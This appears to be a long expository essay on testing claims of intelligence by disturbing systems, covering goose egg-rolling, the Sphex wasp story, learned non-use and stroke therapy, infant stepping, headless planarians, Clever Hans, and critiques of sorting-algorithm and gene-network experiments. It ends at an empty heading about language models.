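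Levin and Resnik point out that brains follow the laws of chemistry too, so chemistry can't be what separates the intelligent from the unintelligent. This answers the common objection that tissues are just following those laws, but not the more careful objection that it is unclear what a mental description adds once we know the mechanism. The philosopher Fred Adams argued along these lines in *Cognition wars* (2018) against attributing cognition to bacteria and plants. In his view, a system that processes information has cognition only if its internal states mean something to it and help to explain its behaviour because of what they mean. The tadpole and salamander experiments do not show that tissues have such states.

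Levin and Resnik reply that the mental description is justified because it leads to discoveries and lets researchers produce complicated results with simple instructions. One of their examples is a 24-hour treatment that set off a year and a half of leg regrowth in a vertebrate. But small triggers commonly have large, well-organized effects in systems that nobody would call intelligent, such as a washing machine that runs a whole programme when someone presses one button. The ratio of result to effort shows how much of the work the system does for itself, which is useful to a doctor or an engineer, but it does not show whether the response is flexible or a fixed routine. To find that out, researchers have to disturb the system further while the response is under way.

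Not all the discoveries depended on the mental description. Pinet and colleagues found the connection with prolactin by comparing gene activity and testing drugs. It is hard to know what would have happened without Levin's framework, and he and Resnik acknowledge that it takes decades to see how fruitful a framework is.

Another rival explanation is evolved feedback. Embryos in the wild meet heat, cold, injuries and copying errors, so natural selection should favour ways of correcting the effects. Some disturbances that seem exotic in the laboratory also occur in nature, such as extra chromosome sets in salamanders. Stuart Newman and his colleagues instead emphasize that cells have inherent physical tendencies to form hollow balls, layers and limb-like outgrowths. Levin and Resnik accept this as part of the explanation but think it can't account for how embryos adjust to surprises. They also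 grant that simple regulation, such as keeping a steady temperature, may be best explained without agency.

Their own list of the characteristics of intelligence helps narrow the disagreement by separating *diversity*, having several ways to reach a goal, from *novelty*, using a way the system has no experience of. The salamanders' kidney tubes are evidence of diversity. The tail eye and the planarians' adaptation to barium are better candidates for novelty, but a general ability to learn from any reliable signal could explain the first, and a standard response to overexcited cells could explain the second, without the animal inventing anything new.

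Much of the remaining argument is about how to define intelligence. By Levin and Resnik's minimal standard, the tadpole's face may well qualify as intelligent, but so does a thermostat. Both sides can accept that tadpoles exposed to thioridazine corrected about 65% of the error in the shape of their eyes and that those exposed to ivermectin got worse. Neither description of the first result, as intelligence or as feedback, is enough to predict the second.

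More demanding claims would need different experiments. To test for learning, which is on Levin and Resnik's list, one could deform the same tadpole's face twice. If the face recovered faster the second time than that of another tadpole of the same age recovering from the same deformity for the first time, it would have done something that a thermostat doesn't do. The experimenter would still need to check that the first treatment had not simply left the tissue softer or prolactin levels high. Some researchers have turned to much simpler models of development, including sorting programs, in which they can inspect every rule.

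## Instincts, lost movements and other behaviour that looked fixed

Two of the best-known examples of rigid instinct come from experiments in which someone interfered with a goose or a wasp in the middle of a seemingly intelligent task.

### The goose and the missing egg

When a greylag goose sees an egg beside her nest, she stretches out her neck, places her bill over the egg and slowly rolls it back. The egg tends to wobble off course, so she also moves her bill from side to side to steady it. Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen, two founders of the modern study of animal behaviour, took the egg away once the goose had started to pull. *Simplification, Innateness, and the Absorption of Meaning from Context* recounts that she still completed the movement, as if tucking the egg under her.

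The title of their 1938 paper, *Taxis and instinctive behaviour pattern in egg-rolling by the Greylag goose*, names two parts of the action. The instinctive pattern is the pull towards the nest, which runs to completion once it has begun. The taxis is the sideways steering, which depends on how the egg moves. Without an egg, the goose pulled more or less straight back and the steering largely stopped. It also stopped when she retrieved a wooden cylinder, which doesn't wobble. The pull therefore looks open-loop and the steering closed-loop, although they blend into one smooth movement in an ordinary retrieval.

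The goose also checks the result, but only after the pull is over. *Konrad Lorenz*, a page from an online psychology textbook, quotes a description in which the egg gets away and the goose returns to the nest, sees the egg still outside, and repeats the whole movement. Each pull lasts a few seconds and looks like a fixed routine, but she keeps trying over a few minutes until the egg is back.

Even the empty pull is weaker evidence of a fixed programme than it seems. In *Fixed Action Pattern*, an online demonstration by the psychologist Richard Marken, a person uses a mouse to keep a cursor on a target until the mouse suddenly stops affecting it. For some time, the person keeps making the movements that would have kept the cursor on the target, and so does a simulated feedback controller. Marken suggests that the goose may similarly be controlling the pressure of the egg against her bill.

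The demonstration shows that a feedback system can keep moving after the variable it controls has disappeared, but not that the goose is such a system. Filming her bill with and without the egg, and comparing its speed, would help to distinguish feedback from a fixed programme. A simple controller that lost the pressure it had been maintaining would tend to pull harder, whereas a fixed programme would continue at its usual pace.

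### The wasp that checked her burrow

The wasp's story is better known among philosophers and computer scientists. A digger wasp paralyses a cricket, drags it to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance and goes inside, apparently to check that all is well. She then comes out and pulls the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches away while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in to check again. In the popular version she does this every time, even when one experimenter moved the cricket 40 times.

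Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, quoted this story in *Scientific American* in 1982 and coined the word "sphexish", after the wasp's Latin name *Sphex*, for mindless behaviour that looks intelligent. The philosopher Daniel Dennett referred to the story repeatedly over 30 years. In his 1984 book *Elbow Room*, he used it to illustrate the fear that people are sphexish too, only less obviously.

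Both men quoted it from a popular 1963 book about the brain by Dean Wooldridge, an engineer. In *The Sphex story*, Keijzer (2013) traced it to the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who published the experiment in 1879. Fabre did move one wasp's cricket 40 times, and wrote that "her persistence vanquished mine and her tactics never varied." The other wasps he tested in that colony were just as persistent.

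Fabre then tried a second colony of the same species some distance away. After two or three repetitions, a wasp seized the cricket by its antennae and dragged it straight into the burrow. Her neighbours did the same, some sooner than others. The next day, in another place, he found wasps that fell for the trick every time. He concluded that the flexible wasps were a minority. Keijzer points out that Fabre gave no reason for treating them as the exception, and that doing so suited his belief that God had created each species with fixed instincts.

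Later retellings left out the rest of the evidence. A 1931 popular biology book by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells described the 40 repetitions, and in the same paragraph reported that an American wasp had eventually dragged her prey straight in. Wooldridge listed this book among his references and told the story in much the same words, but he left out the American wasp and Fabre's name. Without the name, the story was harder to check.

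The entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham did the American test. Gerard Baerends, a student of Tinbergen's, later tried the experiment on a species that hunts caterpillars, Walter Teschner tried it on several species, and Jane Brockmann included it in a five-year field study.

| Experimenter | Wasps | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fabre, 1879 | Several colonies of one species | Some wasps never changed, one of them in 40 trials, while in one colony they began dragging the cricket in after a few |
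| The Peckhams, around 1900 | One wasp, tested on three days | She dragged the prey in after four, four and seven repetitions |
| Baerends, 1941 | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Up to 20 repetitions before a wasp changed |
| Teschner, 1959 | *Ammophila sabulosa* | No more than three or four repetitions |
| Brockmann, 1985 | 31 wasps of the Peckhams' species | 12 repeated the visit all 15 times, 10 dragged the prey in sooner, five gave up looking for it, and four did not finish for other reasons |

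The table doesn't support the claim that digger wasps repeat themselves endlessly, nor does it show that they learn quickly. Among Brockmann's wasps that either changed or completed the test, slightly more than half were still repeating the visit at the end. The Peckhams' wasp needed more repetitions on her last day than on her first, the opposite of what one would expect if she had been learning. The experiments also stopped at different points. Some of Brockmann's 12 persistent wasps might have changed on a sixteenth trial, as some of Baerends's did after even more trials. By the rule of three, even Fabre's 40 trials are compatible with his wasp having about a 7% chance of pulling the cricket straight in on each trial, if the trials were independent.

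Repeating the visit may also have a purpose, though the story assumes it has none. Teschner noticed that some wasps enter the burrow head first and use the visit to turn round, so they come out facing their prey and can grab it. A wasp that skipped the visit would need another way to turn. Brockmann thought repositioning the prey was almost certainly an adaptation, because prey can easily get stuck if a wasp pulls it in backwards. When she finally put the prey where the wasp had left it, the wasp always drew it in, so the visits depended on where the prey was.

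Sometimes the disturbance happens naturally. Teschner watched a wasp on a steep slope. The wasp's caterpillar slipped away six times as she turned round at the entrance. On the seventh attempt she seized it by the middle instead of the front, dragged it above the entrance and braked it with her legs while she turned.

The wasp species that repeated a few movements in the same order up to 20 times for Baerends was much more flexible about how much food it brought each larva. These wasps look after several nests at once and bring caterpillars to each over several days. Baerends gave them plaster nests so that he could change the number of caterpillars inside. When a wasp visited a nest, she adjusted how many caterpillars she brought according to what she had found there, and the effect lasted through that day and even the next.

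Keijzer suggests two reasons why the story has lasted. Fabre could use it to separate insects from human minds, while Wooldridge and Dennett could use it to argue that human minds are mechanisms too, so neither side had much reason to question it. The story may also be striking because an animal under an experimenter's complete control no longer looks like an agent. Both hypotheses are plausible, but he does not test them.

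### Monkeys that stopped using an arm

In 1895 the British physiologists Frederick Mott and Charles Sherrington cut the nerve roots that carry sensation from one of a monkey's arms to its spinal cord. They did not cut the nerves that carry commands to the muscles, but the monkey stopped using the arm. Mott and Sherrington concluded that voluntary movement depends on sensation from the limb.

From the 1950s onwards, the American psychologist Edward Taub and his colleagues repeated the operation and also tied down the good arm. The monkeys began to use the numb one, in some cases within hours, even though they might not have used it for years. Monkeys that had lost sensation in both arms also used them. The movements were clumsy, but they showed that a monkey could still move an arm it couldn't feel.

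Taub called the problem *learned non-use*. The operation temporarily depresses activity in the spinal cord, so the monkey's early attempts to use the arm fail, and it may fall or drop its food. It gets by with its other limbs and stops trying to use the arm. Months later the cord has recovered, but the monkey doesn't discover this because it no longer tries. Tying down the good arm gives it a reason to try, much as food gave Tolman and Honzik's rats a reason to use what they knew of the maze.

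This explanation also predicts that a monkey that can't try to use the numb arm during the early period won't learn that trying is useless. Taub tested this by restraining the numb arm for about three months after the operation, and the monkeys used it once he released it. When the good arm was restrained for only a day or two, monkeys went back to using only that arm once they were free, but after a longer restraint they continued to use both. The groups were small, but non-use that depends on early failure is hard to explain by the loss of sensation alone.

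### From monkeys to stroke patients

Taub thought that some people who neglect an arm after a stroke might also have learned not to use it. In *constraint-induced movement therapy*, a patient wears a mitt or sling on the better hand for most of the day and practises intensively with the weaker one. In a small trial that Taub and his colleagues published in 1993, four patients who received this treatment improved much more than five who did not, although their strokes had happened at least a year earlier.

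The largest early trial, EXCITE, was led by the American researcher Steven Wolf and published in 2006. It included 222 people who had had a stroke three to nine months before. Half or slightly fewer wore the mitt for up to 90% of their waking hours for two weeks and trained for as long as six hours each weekday. The others received whatever care they would normally have had, which for some was none. A year later the results were as follows:

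| Measure | Constraint therapy | Usual care |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average time to perform a set of arm tasks | Fell from 19.3 to 9.3 seconds | Fell from 24.0 to 17.7 seconds |
| Patients' own rating of how much they used the arm, from 0 to 5 | Rose from 1.21 to 2.13 | Rose from 1.15 to 1.65 |

The therapy helped, but the trial does not show how much of the benefit came from restraining the good hand, because the treated patients also had many more hours of practice. To take part, patients had to be able to at least partly extend the wrist and fingers of the weak hand, so the results don't apply to people whose hand is completely paralysed.

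Later evidence has been less encouraging. A 2015 Cochrane review by Corbetta and colleagues covered 42 trials with 1,453 participants. It found a modest benefit in arm movement, about a third of a standard deviation, but no convincing reduction in disability. Starting intensive treatment early may be harmful. In a trial that Dromerick and colleagues published in 2009, 52 patients began treatment about ten days after their strokes, and those who received the most intensive version had improved less after three months than the others.

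There is also some doubt about whether the therapy reveals a hidden ability. In 2013, Kitago and colleagues measured the arm movements of ten long-term patients before and after treatment. The patients did better on practical tasks, but their movements had not become more normal. They had probably learned better ways to work around the damage. The monkeys are a poor model for these patients, at least, because the patients' therapy seems to have taught a new skill more than it released an existing one.

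### Infants who step in water

A newborn held upright with its feet touching a surface makes movements that look like walking. These usually disappear within a couple of months, long before the infant walks. For decades the standard explanation was that the maturing brain suppresses a primitive reflex.

The American psychologist Esther Thelen doubted this because infants who have stopped stepping still kick when they lie on their backs. In 1982 she and Donna Fisher compared the two movements and found that they used the joints and muscles in much the same way. It seemed odd that the brain would suppress a movement only when the infant was upright. Thelen suggested that the infants' legs had become too heavy for them, since babies gain fat faster than muscle in the first months.

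She, Fisher and Robyn Ridley-Johnson tested this in 1984 with groups of about a dozen infants around four weeks old. Adding small weights to the legs, to imitate the next few weeks of growth, made the infants step less. Holding them upright with their legs in warm water, which carried much of the weight, made them step more. The weights are important evidence because water changes more than the load on the legs. Its warmth, for example, might make an infant more lively. Since adding weight and supporting it had opposite effects, the load is the most likely explanation for both.

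In another experiment Thelen held seven-month-olds over a small motorized treadmill. Many of them took alternating steps, although they did not step on a stationary floor. The belt supplies part of this movement by stretching each leg backwards, and the stretch may help trigger the leg's forward swing.

The experiments show that infants can still make the stepping movement and that weight can suppress it, but not that weight is the only reason it disappears. The brain could also be sending a weaker command to the legs, and infants would still step more in water because lighter legs need less force. In 1972, Philip Zelazo and colleagues had reported on 24 infants, some of whom practised stepping for a few minutes every day. Those infants continued to step, and walked at about 10 months on average, compared with about 12 months for one of the comparison groups. Practice might have strengthened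 their legs, as Thelen's account suggests, or kept a pattern of nerve activity in use, as Zelazo believed.

### Flatworms that respond better without a head

A habit hid the monkeys' ability, and the infants' was probably hidden mostly by weight. In flatworms, the head may hide an ability. Intact planarians placed in a weak electric field move towards the cathode, the negative electrode. In *Head removal enhances planarian electrotaxis*, Sabry, Wang and colleagues (2022) put *Dugesia japonica* worms in water-filled troughs 6 centimetres long, applied 2 volts, and swapped the electrodes halfway through so that a responsive worm would have to turn round. They also checked that the worms were not following water currents or differences in temperature or acidity.

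When the researchers cut worms in two, the tails still headed for the cathode without a brain, though more slowly than whole worms. The heads could move well, but after a cut in front of the feeding tube they wandered at random, as they did without an electric field. A smaller tail piece did better than a larger head piece, so size alone did not explain the difference.

The next experiment followed individual worms that had all moved towards the cathode when intact. The researchers cut them down to head pieces and divided these into two groups. Both groups received the same number of cuts, but the last cuts included decapitation in one group and only a nick at the tip of the nose in the other. A day later, the decapitated pieces moved clearly towards the cathode, and the pieces that still had their heads did not. Injury or healing is therefore unlikely to have caused the change.

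Sabry and colleagues conclude that the head inhibits the response. The inhibition is incomplete, since whole worms still respond, and it seems to depend on the head's size relative to the body. Among head pieces, those with proportionately smaller heads responded more strongly. Small whole worms, which have relatively large heads, responded less reliably than large ones.

"Inhibition" could mean at least two things here. The head might send a signal that suppresses the response in the rest of the body. Or, as the researchers suggest, the trunk's lengthwise nerves could align the worm with the field, while the head's nerves run in all directions and give it no particular direction to face. The head would then mask the response without sending a signal to suppress it. Blocking communication between head and trunk, without removing either, would help distinguish these explanations. The result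 may also be specific to this species or to weak fields, since earlier experimenters, who used other planarians and higher voltages, reported that head pieces moved towards the cathode.

### The horse that watched its questioners

In the early 1900s Wilhelm von Osten, a retired schoolteacher in Berlin, exhibited a horse called Hans that appeared to do arithmetic, read, and tell the time. Hans answered by tapping a hoof. In September 1904 a commission that included the psychologist Carl Stumpf looked for trickery and found none. Hans also answered other people correctly when von Osten was absent, which seemed to rule out secret signals from his owner.

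But those other people also knew the answers. Stumpf's student Oskar Pfungst arranged tests in which the questioner did not know them. In one, the questioner held up a numbered card, sometimes without having looked at it. In another, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered a number into Hans's ear, so that neither knew the sum. Pfungst also put large blinders on Hans to control whether the horse could see the questioner.

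| Test | Correct when Hans could get help from the questioner | Correct when he could not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading a number from a card | 98% | 8% |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Answering with blinders on | 89% with the questioner in view | 6% with the questioner out of view |

Pfungst then found that Hans was watching people's movements. After asking a question, people leaned forward slightly to look at the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they relaxed and their heads rose very slightly, and he stopped. Pfungst could make the horse start and stop by making these movements deliberately, without asking anything.

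Until then, Hans's many correct answers had impressed people. But when the questioner knows the answer, a horse that can read people will do as well as one that can do sums. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1, and no number of successes can favour arithmetic over reading people. Failures can mislead too, since Hans might have been upset or bored. But he answered well when he could see someone who knew the answer, so he most likely failed because he couldn't do the sums.

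The horse had learned to respond to movements so slight that experienced observers had missed them and the questioners did not know they were making them. Pfungst later took the horse's place, tapping with his hand while people concentrated on a number. Of the 25 people he tested, 23 gave him the signal to stop without realizing it.

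## Tests on sorting programs and simulated gene networks

Short computer programs are useful for testing the perturbation method because anyone can read the rules they follow, which was impossible with Clever Hans. An experimenter can disturb a program, draw a conclusion about its abilities, and then check the conclusion against the rules.

*Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis* (Zhang, Goldstein and Levin, 2024) reports experiments on sorting algorithms, the standard procedures computers use to put numbers in order. These algorithms are only a few lines of code, so a surprising ability can't be explained by an undiscovered mechanism, as it always might be in a living cell. The researchers treat the ordered row of numbers as a simple model of a body with its organs in the right sequence, such as a tadpole's face after its displaced parts have moved back.

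### Numbers that sort themselves

In an ordinary sorting program, a central controller moves all the numbers. Zhang and colleagues instead gave each number, which they call a cell, its own copy of one of three rules:

- **Bubble:** a cell swaps with its left neighbour if that neighbour is larger, or with its right neighbour if that one is smaller.
- **Insertion:** a cell swaps only with a larger left neighbour, and only once all the numbers to its left are in order.
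- **Selection:** a cell has a target position, at first the far left. If the number there is larger than its own, the two swap, however far apart they are. If it is smaller, the target moves one place to the right.

All three rules sorted rows of 100 numbers. The researchers then froze some of the cells. A movable frozen cell never starts a swap, but other cells can still swap with it. An immovable one takes no part in any swap. As the error count, they used the number of cells that were smaller than the cell to their left at the end. These are the averages over 100 runs:

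| Rule and type of frozen cell | One frozen cell | Two | Three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bubble, movable | 0 | 0.80 | 2.64 |
| Selection, movable | 2.24 | 4.36 | 13.24 |
| Bubble, immovable | 1.91 | 3.72 | 5.37 |
| Selection, immovable | 1.00 | 1.96 | 2.91 |

The versions with a central controller made more errors.

The paper does not derive these error counts, but some of them follow from the sorting rules. A bubble cell moves one place at a time, so it can never pass an immovable cell, and the numbers on each side are sorted separately. The largest number on the left ends up next to the frozen cell, and so does the smallest number on the right. This leaves one error on the left unless the frozen cell is larger than everything there, and one on the right unless it is smaller than everything there. With m numbers on a side, the chance of no error on that side is 1/(m + 1), which averages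 about 0.052 over all positions in a row of 100. The expected number of errors is therefore 2 × (1 − 0.052), or 1.90. The same reasoning gives 3.67 errors for two frozen cells and 5.35 for three, very close to the measured values. Bubble cells stop at an immovable obstacle, like James's iron filings against the card, rather than finding a way around it.

Selection cells can swap across the immovable cell, so the other 99 numbers can be sorted around it. Selection sort makes only one error, the fewest possible with one immovable cell in the wrong place.

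The results for movable cells are harder to explain. With one frozen cell, bubble sort made no errors, as expected, because every misordered pair includes a cell that can start a swap. With three frozen cells, errors should remain only between two frozen neighbours, so there should be at most two, but the reported average is 2.64. Either the program differed from its published description or some runs stopped early.

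### A step backwards that depends on the measure

Zhang and colleagues also report that their algorithms show *delayed gratification*, meaning that they temporarily move away from a goal in order to get closer to it later. They measure progress by *sortedness*, the percentage of cells that are larger than the cell to their left. When sortedness falls and then recovers, they calculate

score = (rise − fall) / fall.

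A score of 0.24 means the rise was 24% larger than the fall before it. For bubble sort, the average score was 0.24 with no frozen cells, 0.29 with one, 0.32 with two and 0.37 with three. For insertion sort, the average increased from 1.10 to 1.19, and selection sort showed no clear trend. The researchers infer that bubble and insertion sort backtrack more when they meet defective cells, which a process moving at random would not do.

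A four-number example that is not in the paper casts doubt on this reading. In the row 3 4 1 2, the bubble rule allows 4 and 1 to swap, which gives 3 1 4 2. The number of neighbouring pairs out of order rises from one (4 and 1) to two (3 and 1, 4 and 2), so sortedness falls.

But we can also count every pair that is out of order, whether or not the two numbers are neighbours. Mathematicians call such a pair an *inversion*. The first row has four inversions: 3 and 1, 3 and 2, 4 and 1, and 4 and 2. The swap put 4 and 1 in the right order, so the second row has only three, and by this measure the swap was a step forwards.

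Every swap in bubble and insertion sort removes exactly one inversion. Suppose that two neighbours a and b swap because a is larger than b. Every other number stays to the left of both or to the right of both, so its order relative to them doesn't change. Only the order of a and b changes, from wrong to right. A sorted row has no inversions, so the number of inversions equals the number of swaps still to be done.

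A row of n different numbers has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and in a random row each pair is out of order half the time. A row of 100 therefore has 2,475 out-of-order pairs on average. In the paper, bubble sort took an average of 2,449 swaps and insertion sort 2,483, close to what one would expect if no swap was wasted.

It is also possible to work out when sortedness will fall. Let x be the number to the left of a, and y the number to the right of b:

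x a b y → x b a y

When bubble sort swaps a and b in the row x a b y, it puts those two in order. The swap creates a new misordered pair on the left if x lies between b and a in size, and another on the right if y does. The number of misordered neighbours therefore rises only if both x and y lie between b and a, as when 3 4 1 2 becomes 3 1 4 2. In a randomly shuffled row, this happens in one in six of the possible swaps away from the ends, so bubble sort will appear to take steps backwards even when there is no obstacle to go around.

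Frozen cells prevent some swaps, but each remaining swap still removes one inversion. By this measure, a bubble-sorting row never moves away from its goal, with or without obstacles. The paper's example of a detour is a cell with the number 3 that takes the fourth place because a frozen cell keeps it from taking the third. This behavior follows the rule for selection sort, the one algorithm whose score did not clearly respond to frozen cells.

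The rise from 0.24 to 0.37 still needs an explanation, since frozen cells evidently change the pattern of falls and recoveries. But the score measures the size of a recovery relative to the fall before it, and does not measure how often falls occur. It would rise if falls became smaller while recoveries stayed the same size, which would hardly be more backtracking. Zhang and colleagues could investigate this by recording inversions as well as sortedness, and by comparing their program with one that makes the permitted swaps in random order.

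The cells do also tolerate errors. They kept sorting whatever they could, although no rule mentions defective cells. A bubble cell keeps comparing itself with its neighbours, so if a swap fails, the next comparison shows the pair still out of order. In the sense used for the heaters, each cell is part of a small closed loop. Zhang and colleagues find the tolerance remarkable partly because they regard the cells as "purely open-loop", with no step that checks whether a move worked, but that is true only of the row as a whole, which nothing monitors. An open-loop sorter would carry out a list of swaps prepared in advance, and a single frozen cell could spoil the rest of the sort.

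### Is it still the same program?

In *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?*, an anonymous forum user, vladiim, objects that once each number moves independently, "you're no longer studying the original algorithm." Vladiim argues that the researchers built a new system of interacting parts, and that people have known for decades that such systems can produce complex patterns from simple rules. In the mathematician John Conway's *Game of Life* from 1970, for example, squares on a grid switch on and off according to the state of their neighbours.

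The user says a podcast by Brett Hall prompted this objection, but the wording is the user's own. In the published summary of *Ep 259*, Hall (2026) calls the sorting work "quite a departure" from Levin's research on worms that regrow their heads, and the episode's full title has a question mark after "Surprising".

The objection holds for any result that requires separate rules for separate cells. The bubble sort that students learn has no such cells, so the result can't be a hidden ability of that program. Zhang and colleagues openly acknowledge that they changed the system. But they also froze cells in the versions with a central controller, and the delayed-gratification scores of bubble and insertion sort rose there too. For that result, the choice of measure is a more serious problem than the change of system.

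### Why cells with the same rule end up together

One experiment does need separate rules, because some cells in a row follow one rule and the rest follow another. Zhang and colleagues assigned the rules at random, and every combination still sorted the numbers completely. But partway through sorting, cells with the same rule tended to be next to each other, although no cell can detect which rule another follows.

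The researchers measured this clustering by the proportion of neighbouring cells that share a rule. When half the cells follow each rule, this proportion should be about 0.5 at the start and again at the end, when only the cells' numbers determine their order. As a control, the researchers ran rows in which the two rules were actually the same. In another version, they used only the numbers 1 to 10, each ten times, so that cells with the same number could remain clustered by rule in a fully sorted row.

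| Rules mixed | Highest clustering | Highest in the control | Repeated numbers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bubble and selection | 0.72, 42% of the way through | 0.65 | 0.65 at the end |
| Bubble and insertion | 0.65, 21% of the way through | 0.61 | Highest at 0.63, 13% of the way through |
| Selection and insertion | 0.69, 19% of the way through | 0.57 | 0.70 at the end |

The paper's text gives the control the peak values shown in the table, while a figure caption puts it close to 50% throughout. Both could be right, because in a row of 100 cells the proportion varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.05, so each run's highest value will be well above 0.5 even if the average over many runs stays close to 0.5. Clustering in the mixed rows exceeds the control by only 0.04 to 0.12 if the paper reports the average of each run's highest value for those rows, or by 0.15 to 0.22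 if it reports the peak of the average curve.

The clustering probably arises because some cells reach their places sooner than others. A row of eight numbers shows how. Suppose that 1, 2, 5 and 8 follow the fast selection rule and that the others follow the slower bubble rule, and mark the selection cells with an asterisk:

7 6 8\* 3 1\* 4 2\* 5\*

At the start, two of the seven neighbouring pairs share a rule. Let the selection cells move first. The 1 swaps with the 7, the 2 with the 6, and the 5 with the 8:

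1\* 2\* 5\* 3 7 4 6 8\*

Now five of the seven pairs share a rule, because the selection cells have gathered on the left and the bubble cells have not yet moved. Four bubble swaps then finish the job:

1\* 2\* 3 4 5\* 6 7 8\*

Only three pairs still share a rule. The clusters formed and broke up without any cell being attracted to its own kind.

The experiment with repeated numbers supports this explanation. Clusters lasted to the end in the two mixtures that included selection sort, which takes only about 1,100 swaps. In the mixture of bubble and insertion sort, which take about the same number of swaps as each other, clustering peaked early. Those two may have clustered at all because an insertion cell has to wait until everything to its left is in order, while a bubble cell can move at once.

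In Thoughtforms Life's *Karl Friston, Adam Goldstein, and Michael Levin discuss active inference and algorithms*, Levin asks whether cells might in effect prefer neighbours that follow the same rule because these are more predictable. Friston, a neuroscientist known for a theory in which living things minimize surprise, replies that the mathematics would allow that description, and adds that he improvised many of his thoughts.

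An experimenter could test the two explanations by varying the cells' speed separately from their rule. If speed causes the clustering, giving half the cells in a row of bubble cells twice as many chances to move should make them cluster, even though all the cells follow the same rule and are equally predictable. The clustering should also shrink if selection cells move only often enough to keep pace with bubble cells.

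Zhang and colleagues also suggest that a particular clustering value, such as 0.69, can be a goal state, but the highest value reached is not necessarily one. They could test this by scattering the clusters halfway through a run and checking whether the row returns to that value.

### Searching for behaviour automatically

In the sorting experiments, people chose a handful of disturbances to test. For more complicated systems, a computer can choose them. Etcheverry, Moulin-Frier and colleagues (2025), in *AI-driven automated discovery tools reveal diverse behavioral competencies of biological networks*, did this with simulated networks of genes, proteins and other molecules that raise or lower one another's levels. Equations describe how the levels change, and a simulation started from given levels usually settles into a steady state, which the researchers call the network's goal state.

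They took 30 published models and recorded the final levels of two molecules at a time, which gave 432 combinations of a model and a pair of molecules. Each endpoint is then a point on a two-dimensional map. The search can change only the starting levels. It begins with some random starts and then repeats four steps:

1. Choose a target point at random from a rectangle somewhat larger than the area reached so far.
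2. Find the earlier run that ended nearest to the target.
3. Change that run's starting levels slightly, at random, and run the simulation again.
4. Record the new endpoint, whether or not it is close to the target.

The researchers call this *curiosity search*. It helps most when many starting states lead to the same place. If 99 in 100 starting states lead to one corner of the map, about 99% of a random search's runs end there. Curiosity search chooses targets all over the map, so when it finds a starting state that leads elsewhere, it tries many variations of that state. On average, it covered more of the map in 290 runs than a random search did in 900. For some networks, the two methods did equally well.

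To test robustness, Etcheverry and colleagues selected a tenth of the trajectories for each network, chosen to cover the map well, and disturbed each one 54 times. Some disturbances added random noise to the levels. Others pushed the network suddenly to a different state or put up a "wall" across the path it had previously taken. The researchers then calculated

sensitivity = average distance between the disturbed and original endpoints / extent of the original trajectory.

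If the original trajectory extends over 10 units and the disturbed runs end an average of 0.5 units from its endpoint, the sensitivity is 0.05. Sensitivity was fairly low for most networks. One network took a complicated path with several loops and still reached the same endpoint after repeated pushes. Another usually followed a path parallel to the original one after a push and ended up somewhere else.

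These scores do not show how the networks recover. A ball in a bowl would also have a low sensitivity to pushes. A wide range of endpoints can have a mundane explanation too. Suppose molecule A turns into molecule B and back again at equal rates. Half the total will end up as A and half as B, so starting with 2 units gives 1 of each, and starting with 10 gives 5 of each. This system has endlessly many endpoints only because nothing creates or destroys the molecules, so the total never changes. The measure of diversity does not distinguish such a system from a network that can settle into different states with the same total.

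Before the search, the researchers discarded any pair of molecules for which they found fewer than four steady states, so it is unsurprising that the remaining pairs could reach many. They also generated 300 random networks of similar size and connectivity, none of which passed this filter. When they relaxed it, even the most versatile random networks reached a much smaller area than the biological ones typically did. This might mean that evolution favours versatile networks, but the random networks also used a more limited type of equation, to which the researchers attribute the lack of steady states.

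In a further test, the search could change the strengths of the connections as well as the starting levels, and the researchers looked for oscillators, which are networks whose levels keep rising and falling. In 5,000 attempts, random search found 42 oscillators and curiosity search found 1,167. Changing the connections creates a new network, so this result shows how well the search can design networks, but it doesn't show what an existing network can do.

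In the peer reviews published with the paper by Etcheverry and colleagues, the reviewers praised the framework but had reservations. One objected that beating random search gives little indication of how many of a network's true steady states the method finds. In response, the researchers added two simple models with known answers. One has a single steady state, and the other has two, which represent health and diabetes. The search found all three, but the researchers acknowledge that random search would usually find them in such easy cases too. Nobody knows how many steady states the search missed in the complicated networks.

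The other reviewer found the evidence for the method's later applications incomplete. One application compares the versatility of networks from different kinds of organism, although the plant and slime mould categories contain only one network each. Another designs a series of drug doses to move a simulated signalling pathway from a state associated with tumours towards a healthier one. The reviewer asked whether designing the doses required the catalogue of behaviours. The researchers replied that they had taken the diseased states where the search for a treatment started from the catalogue.

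### Can a gene network learn?

A network can reach many endpoints from many starting points without memory. To test for memory, an experimenter checks whether the network responds differently to the same signal after different experiences. Biswas, Clawson and Levin (2022), in *Learning in Transcriptional Network Models*, define *trainability* as the ability to change future behaviour because of past experience. They are interested in it partly because doctors might be able to control a trainable network with a pattern of stimuli, without altering its genes. Researchers train such simulated networks with pulses that raise or suppress the levels of chosen molecules.

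One type of test follows Ivan Pavlov's experiments on dogs. The experimenter chooses a trigger that already produces a response and a neutral signal that doesn't, presents them together, and then checks whether the neutral signal alone now produces the response. For example, a small invented network could pass this test using a memory gene that switches on when the trigger and the neutral signal arrive together, and then keeps itself on. The network responds to the trigger at any time, but to the neutral signal only if the memory gene is on.

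| Stage | Signal | Memory gene afterwards | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | Neutral signal alone | Off | No |
| Before training | Trigger alone | Off | Yes |
| Training | Both together | On | Yes |
| Test | Neutral signal alone | On | Yes |

This network passes the test although its rules and connections never change. Its internal state does change, as in the combination lock, whose response to the last digit depends on the digits before it. A network with fixed connections can therefore learn in this minimal sense.

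A fair test also needs a control in which the network receives the same signals the same number of times, but never together. In this control, the invented network doesn't respond to the neutral signal. A network that did respond might have become more sensitive to everything, which would not be an association between two signals. That sensitivity could still matter in medicine, since earlier doses of a drug can change the effect of later ones.

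The invented network can learn only the one association its designer built in, and it can never forget that association. For a more demanding test, an experimenter could pair the trigger with several different neutral signals, or repeat a neutral signal alone after training to see whether the response fades. If it does, the experimenter could train the network again and check whether it learns faster the second time. A self-sustaining switch would fail all of these tests without additional parts.

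## Language models tested under changed prompts, tools and attempts

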